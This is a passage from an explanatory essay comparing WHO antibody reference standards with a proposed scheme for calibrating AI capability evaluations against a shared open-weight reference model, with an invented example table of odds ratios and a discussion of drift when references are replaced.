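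About three months after WHO declared an emergency, and before its unit was finished, scientists had a provisional sample, plasma from a single recovered patient. They later measured it against the official sample, so that more than 250 users could convert their earlier results. AI evaluators could also start with an imperfect reference and later measure it against a better one.

Scientists estimated the protective level separately from the unit. *Neutralisation Hierarchy of SARS-CoV-2 Variants of Concern Using Standardised, Quantitative Neutralisation Assays* cites an estimate of about 54 units per millilitre. The official sample came from people infected in the first wave, when the virus varied little. As new variants spread, scientists could revise the protective level without changing the unit.

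For AI, the shared sample would be a reference model with open weights. Each evaluator would test it and the new model in the same way, then report how the two models compare. The invented example below uses odds, meaning successes divided by failures.

| | Reference model succeeds | New model succeeds | New model's odds ÷ reference model's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator with a small token budget | 40 percent | 60 percent | 2.25 |
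| Evaluator with a large token budget | 50 percent | 69 percent | 2.23 |

The evaluators disagree by nine points about the new model but almost agree on how much better it is than the reference. Reporting results relative to the reference would reduce the problem of elicitation without forcing everyone to use one procedure.

Measuring a model against a reference model works only if extra effort helps both about equally. If a newer model makes much better use of a large token budget, evaluators with different budgets would report different ratios. Antibody tests have a similar weakness, because some detect antibodies that others miss. *Harmonization of Determination of SARS-CoV-2 Antibodies* reviews several studies in which the WHO sample brought different tests only slightly closer together, or not at all. Knezevic and colleagues also warn against applying a protective level to a test that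 measures something unrelated to protection, as people have done with measles and rubella. Similarly, an AI limit based on a hacking test would be meaningless for biology, even if the hacking and biology tests used the same reference model.

Samples of a biological standard run out, and WHO's experts then measure a replacement against the old one. They do this routinely, and approved 12 new or replacement standards and reagents at a single meeting in April 2026, according to NIBSC's *New standards established at WHO Expert Committee on Biological Standardisation April meeting* (2026). A model's weights don't run out, but a reference model would soon be too weak to compare with the best new ones. Each replacement could introduce a small error. If ten replacements in a row were each 3 percent too high relative to the one before, the unit would drift by about 34 percent (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). At two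 replacements a year, that would take five years.

Biologists have retired some of these units. Once chemists could fully identify vitamins and antibiotics, laboratories began to weigh them instead, and they now routinely measure human insulin by mass as well. AI researchers can't yet tell how dangerous a model is by examining its weights, so they can only compare what models do.
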